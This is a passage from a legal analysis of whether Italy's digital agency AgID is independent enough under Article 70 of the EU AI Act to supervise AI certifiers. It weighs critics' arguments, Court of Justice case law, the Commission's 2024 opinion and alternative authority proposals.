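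It is unconfirmed whether AgID has designated any certifier yet. Any designation would appear in the Commission's public list under Article 35 of the Act. AgID needs to designate certifiers before December 2027 so that they have time to assess systems before the duties begin.

During 2027, the government will mostly influence AgID's budget, procedures and guidelines. Disputed audits and suspensions are more likely from 2028. Italy must hold a general election by the end of 2027, so a different government may be supervising AgID by then.

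## Whether AgID is independent enough for the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets a general standard of independence for all national AI authorities and a stricter one for those that oversee AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. AgID must meet only the general standard because it supervises certifiers and does not inspect AI systems. Critics argue that AgID fails even this standard because the Prime Minister's office supervises it.

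### The legal tests

Article 70(1) requires notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities to "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias", to keep their work objective and ensure the Act is applied. Their members must refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. A member state that respects these principles may give the tasks to one authority or several, depending on its organisational needs. The article does not define independence or specify from whom the authorities must be independent.

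Article 28 adds that a member state must set up and run its notifying authority so that "no conflict of interest arises with conformity assessment bodies", the Act's term for certifiers. The people who decide whether to notify a certifier must be different from those who assessed it. The authority may not do certification work or offer consultancy on a commercial or competitive basis, and it must have enough competent staff.

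AgID could separate assessors from deciders fairly easily by having Accredia assess applicants and making the decisions itself. If AgID does the assessments too, it will need two sets of specialists, which is harder for a small agency with no new money.

Article 74(8) concerns market surveillance of high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes. A member state must assign this surveillance to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice.

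### The standard for data protection authorities

EU law requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", and the EU Court of Justice interprets this strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data. The Court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the requirement, since an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisor.

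In 2012 the Court ruled against Austria, even though Austrian law barred instructions to the members of its data protection authority. The member who ran the authority's daily business was a federal official with a superior, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work.

AgID would fail this test. The table compares its position with the main conditions in the 2016 directive.

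| Condition for a data protection authority | AgID's position |
|---|---|
| Members neither seek nor take instructions from anyone | Butti issues a directive with objectives every year |
| Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints members by a transparent procedure | The Prime Minister or a delegate appoints the director general after a public selection, which probably meets the condition |
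| Members serve at least four years | The director general serves three years, renewable |
| Removal is possible only for serious misconduct or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the post | AgID's own texts give the director general no special protection |
| The authority chooses its own staff and alone directs them | The director general directs the staff, within a legal cap on numbers |
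| The authority has a separate budget, and financial control does not affect its independence | AgID has its own budget, but Butti must approve it |

Italy would therefore have to change AgID's status if the AI Act held it to the data protection standard of independence. Whether the Act holds a notifying authority to that standard depends on how much independence Article 70 requires.

### The critics' argument

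The argument against AgID has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Article 70 requires AI authorities to be independent of the government.
2. An agency that the government supervises is not independent of it.
3. AgID therefore does not qualify as a notifying authority.

In January 2025, three Italian digital rights groups, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, made the fullest case that AgID is not independent enough in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale*. They defined an independent authority as one outside the government's political direction, with an appointment procedure that excludes influence from the executive. They argued that AgID and ACN exist to carry out government policy and that the Prime Minister's office has discretion over who leads them. They wanted a new independent authority to handle notification and the competition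 authority, AGCM, to handle market surveillance.

*Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), the original proposal by Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, was more specific about safeguards. Parliament would choose the members, no minister would be responsible for their work, and their terms would be longer than a parliamentary term. The model was Italy's anti-corruption authority, whose board members serve a single six-year term. The proposal also argued against AgID because it was already busy with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet.

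Academics have criticised the choice of AgID and ACN since the law passed. Speziale (2026), in *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale*, assesses it against Article 70 of the AI Act, compares it with the French model and calls for independent oversight of high-risk systems. Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre university, told a Chamber committee on 21 July that the agencies lack the autonomy from government that the Act requires (*Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*, 2026). She warned of a "short circuit" between controllers and controlled when the agencies have to check public bodies and the executive.

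That warning applies more to ACN's inspections of public bodies' AI systems than to AgID's work. Numerico also said that the Act provides for a single autonomous agency, but Article 70 expressly allows several authorities.

### Does Article 70 require independence from the government?

The wording of Article 70 gives the critics a good starting point. It lists independence alongside impartiality and absence of bias, so independence presumably means more than fair decisions. In the German case, the Court of Justice said that independence for a public body normally means acting freely, without instructions or pressure. Garante Privacy (2024) added an argument based on purpose in a submission made before the Act was final. It called the three requirements a direct consequence of the "constitutional" dimension of EU rules on AI. An authority that protects people's rights may have to act against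 the state, so it needs distance from it.

The rest of the Act suggests a weaker requirement. Article 70 governs how authorities must use their powers, but omits the detailed guarantees on instructions, terms and dismissal found in data protection law. Article 74(8) applies those guarantees to policing, borders, justice and democracy. Article 74(8) would have little purpose if Article 70 already imposed them on every AI authority.

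EU product law supports the same reading. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, also requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and ministries carry out market surveillance in Italy and elsewhere. Article 28, whose conflict-of-interest rules concern certifiers rather than ministers, closely follows a 2008 EU template for product legislation, under which ministries commonly serve as notifying authorities.

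The most convincing reading of "independently" in Article 70 is that a government may supervise an AI authority's budget, general objectives and performance, but nobody, including the government, may dictate its decisions in individual cases. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this. In a 2018 case about Polish rail accident investigators, it linked independence to the specific bodies that a law requires an authority to be independent from. Article 70 names no such bodies, so a court could still adopt the critics' reading.

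The government has not defended its choice in this much detail. *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026) reports that when the Council of Ministers first approved the decrees in June 2026, Undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano said they implemented the EU regulation and came from "constant dialogue" with the EU. The Governo italiano's explanatory report on the powers decree treats the choice of AgID and ACN as settled because Law 132/2025 had already designated them. Neither statement explains how a supervised agency exercises its powers independently. The government's best defence is the comparison with Article 74(8) and ordinary product law.

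### Does supervision allow interference in single cases?

The second premise is true if independence means "complete independence", as the Austrian case shows. If Article 70 only protects individual decisions, the premise is less certain, because Butti can ask for a review of a certifier but cannot decide the review's result.

EU law strengthens this limit because the AI Act prevails over conflicting national rules. In a 1989 case involving the city of Milan, the Court of Justice held that administrative bodies, as well as courts, must set such rules aside. If Butti ordered AgID to designate a certifier or drop a suspension, AgID would have to refuse, even if the 1999 decree on government agencies allowed the order.

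A request to audit one company is harder to judge. It could come from a genuine complaint, and Article 70 does not stop a minister from passing on information. But if ministers asked only about the competitors of a favoured company, their requests could bias AgID's work even if each audit were fair.

The critics do not cite any case in which Butti has interfered with a certifier. They object to the structure, because a director general who wants another term may anticipate the supervisor's wishes. The law forbids AgID to give in to such pressure but does little to reduce it. The German judgment supports the critics' argument, even if it does not bind AgID.

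On the more convincing reading of Article 70, AgID can lawfully be the notifying authority as long as the government stays out of individual decisions. Critics read the article as ruling AgID out even if the government promises not to interfere.

### Promoting AI while supervising its certifiers

AgID's duties could also conflict with each other, even if it were fully independent of the government. It has to promote AI as well as supervise the companies that certify it. An agency that wants more Italian AI products on the market may be reluctant to suspend a certifier that many of them depend on.

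In an interview reported by Bertuzzi (2024) in *Italy's approach to implementing EU's AI rulebook*, AgID's director general, Mario Nobile, favoured regulation that actively promotes the use of AI in industry. He also wanted objective indicators so that national authorities would apply the Act consistently, which would make favouritism easier to detect.

The AI Act does not prohibit an authority from both promoting and supervising AI. It requires national authorities to set up regulatory sandboxes and allows them to advise small companies, so their role already includes some promotion. Article 28 prohibits conflicts of interest with certifiers, but a general wish to see the AI industry grow is probably too remote to count as one.

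The risk is more concrete in the joint sandbox with ACN. If a certifier rejects a system that AgID helped test there, AgID has some reason to defend its trial. AgID could reduce this risk by keeping sandbox staff out of decisions about certifiers, although Article 28 only requires that the people who assess certifiers be different from those who make the decisions.

Money could also affect AgID's impartiality, in the opposite direction, because the income from its fines gives it a financial reason to be strict.

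### The Commission's opinion of November 2024

The European Commission commented on Italy's AI bill before Parliament passed it, under an EU procedure that requires member states to notify draft technical rules for products and online services. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* dates the resulting detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, to 5 November 2024 and lists "the need for independence of national AI authorities" among its points.

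The legal scholars Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, and Agrati describe a narrower document, which they date to 4 November. They report that it objected only to Article 5 of the bill, which favoured data centres in Italy, and Article 23, which required labels on AI-generated content. Both rely on an annex to the record of a Chamber sitting on 11 November.

The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same opinion. Formal objections would naturally concern Articles 5 and 23, which contained the technical rules that Italy had notified. The Commission could also comment on the choice of an authority, although that is not a technical rule. The Senate's later changes support the broader account. According to Agrati, senators amended the definition of AI models and the rules on patients, the professions and the courts, all of which are on Hogan Lovells'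 list.

Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes learned of the Commission's opinion from documents of the Senate's EU policy committee. By their account, the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities needed the level of independence set out in Directive 2016/680. The groups took this to cover everything AgID and ACN do. They acknowledged that the directive allows governments to appoint an authority's members, but argued that it still rules out agencies that follow government policy.

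The Commission's comment more likely concerned only the areas in Article 74(8), because that is where the AI Act uses the 2016 directive as a standard for national authorities. Applying the comment to every authority would have gone beyond the Act. If this reading is right, the Commission was warning about ACN's oversight of AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts, and did not find AgID unfit to be the notifying authority. This is an inference from the Act, since the groups' account does not mention such a limit.

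### The surveillance role given to the Garante

Parliament kept AgID and ACN in the bill and did not give the Garante the Article 74(8) role. In May 2025 the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, complained in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* that the bill ignored the Garante's earlier comments. He asked for that role and a seat on the Coordination Committee, but Law 132/2025 gave the Garante neither.

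Article 5 of the draft powers decree filled the more important gap by naming the Garante as market surveillance authority for the systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. In July 2026 Stanzione's second *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* described this as a requirement of the Act. Strictly, Italy could have chosen another body with the same guarantees, but ACN would not have qualified.

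The change also takes some sensitive work away from AgID's certifiers. Under Article 43 of the Act, the Garante must act as the certifier when police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment.

Padella wrote in *AI Act all'italiana* (July 2026) that the government had "substantially ignored" the Garante's request to oversee high-risk systems. That is too strong, given Article 5, but the Garante did not get the wider role of general market surveillance authority. Stanzione told the Chamber that giving it this role would have simplified the system and reduced administrative burdens.

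The Garante did not object to AgID's status in its formal opinion of 14 July 2026, which it publicised on 29 July. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) called the draft broadly consistent with the AI Act. It made its approval subject to four changes:

- the power to issue guidelines in its own areas;
- its usual procedure for fines, including the rules on where the money goes;
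- a clear rule on whether the state is directly responsible for assessments that the Garante carries out;
- a part in sandbox projects that use personal data.

It also said it did not have enough funding for the new work. AGCM, another independent authority, was even more supportive. In *Memoria del Presidente dell'Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato*, Valentino praised the draft and asked only that AGCM join the Coordination Committee when its own responsibilities were involved.

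These opinions only slightly weaken the claim that AgID's appointment plainly breaks EU law, because Law 132/2025 had already designated the authorities and both institutions concentrated on their own powers.

The Council of Ministers gave the decree final approval on 4 August 2026, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). The government therefore met its October deadline for adoption. It is unconfirmed whether the final text includes the Garante's four changes.

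### A separate authority

The Democratic Party had proposed a different arrangement in September 2024. In *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*, Basso, Boccia and colleagues (2024) called for a three-member authority in Genoa, with "full independence of judgement and evaluation", to handle both certifiers and AI systems. They argued that AI needed the same independent oversight as privacy and anti-corruption. The digital rights groups say the bill drew on their proposal.

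Members would serve a single five-year term. Anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years could not apply, and a lottery would fill the posts from among the eligible candidates. The authority would start with 50 staff and receive €15 million a year from 2026, funded by a levy on larger online service providers.

The bill would have given the authority much more protection than AgID has, but the Council of Ministers would still have formally approved its members. The Council could also have removed the whole board if the authority stopped functioning, though only with the support of two-thirds of the relevant parliamentary committees. The authority would have both supervised AI and promoted it, by encouraging AI development and partnerships between public bodies and companies.

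Creating a new agency does not guarantee independence. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, dates from 2023 and comes under the ministry responsible for digital policy. Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes noted that Spanish civil society groups then had to ask for a greater say in its design. If Article 70 excludes government agencies, it rules out AESIA as well as AgID.

### Who could settle the dispute

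The Commission could bring infringement proceedings against Italy, which might end in a ruling from the Court of Justice. In July 2025, Agrati thought the risk of proceedings over the AI bill remained, although her concerns were about other provisions. A certifier could also raise Article 70 when challenging an AgID decision in an Italian administrative court, and that court could ask the Court of Justice what "independently" means.
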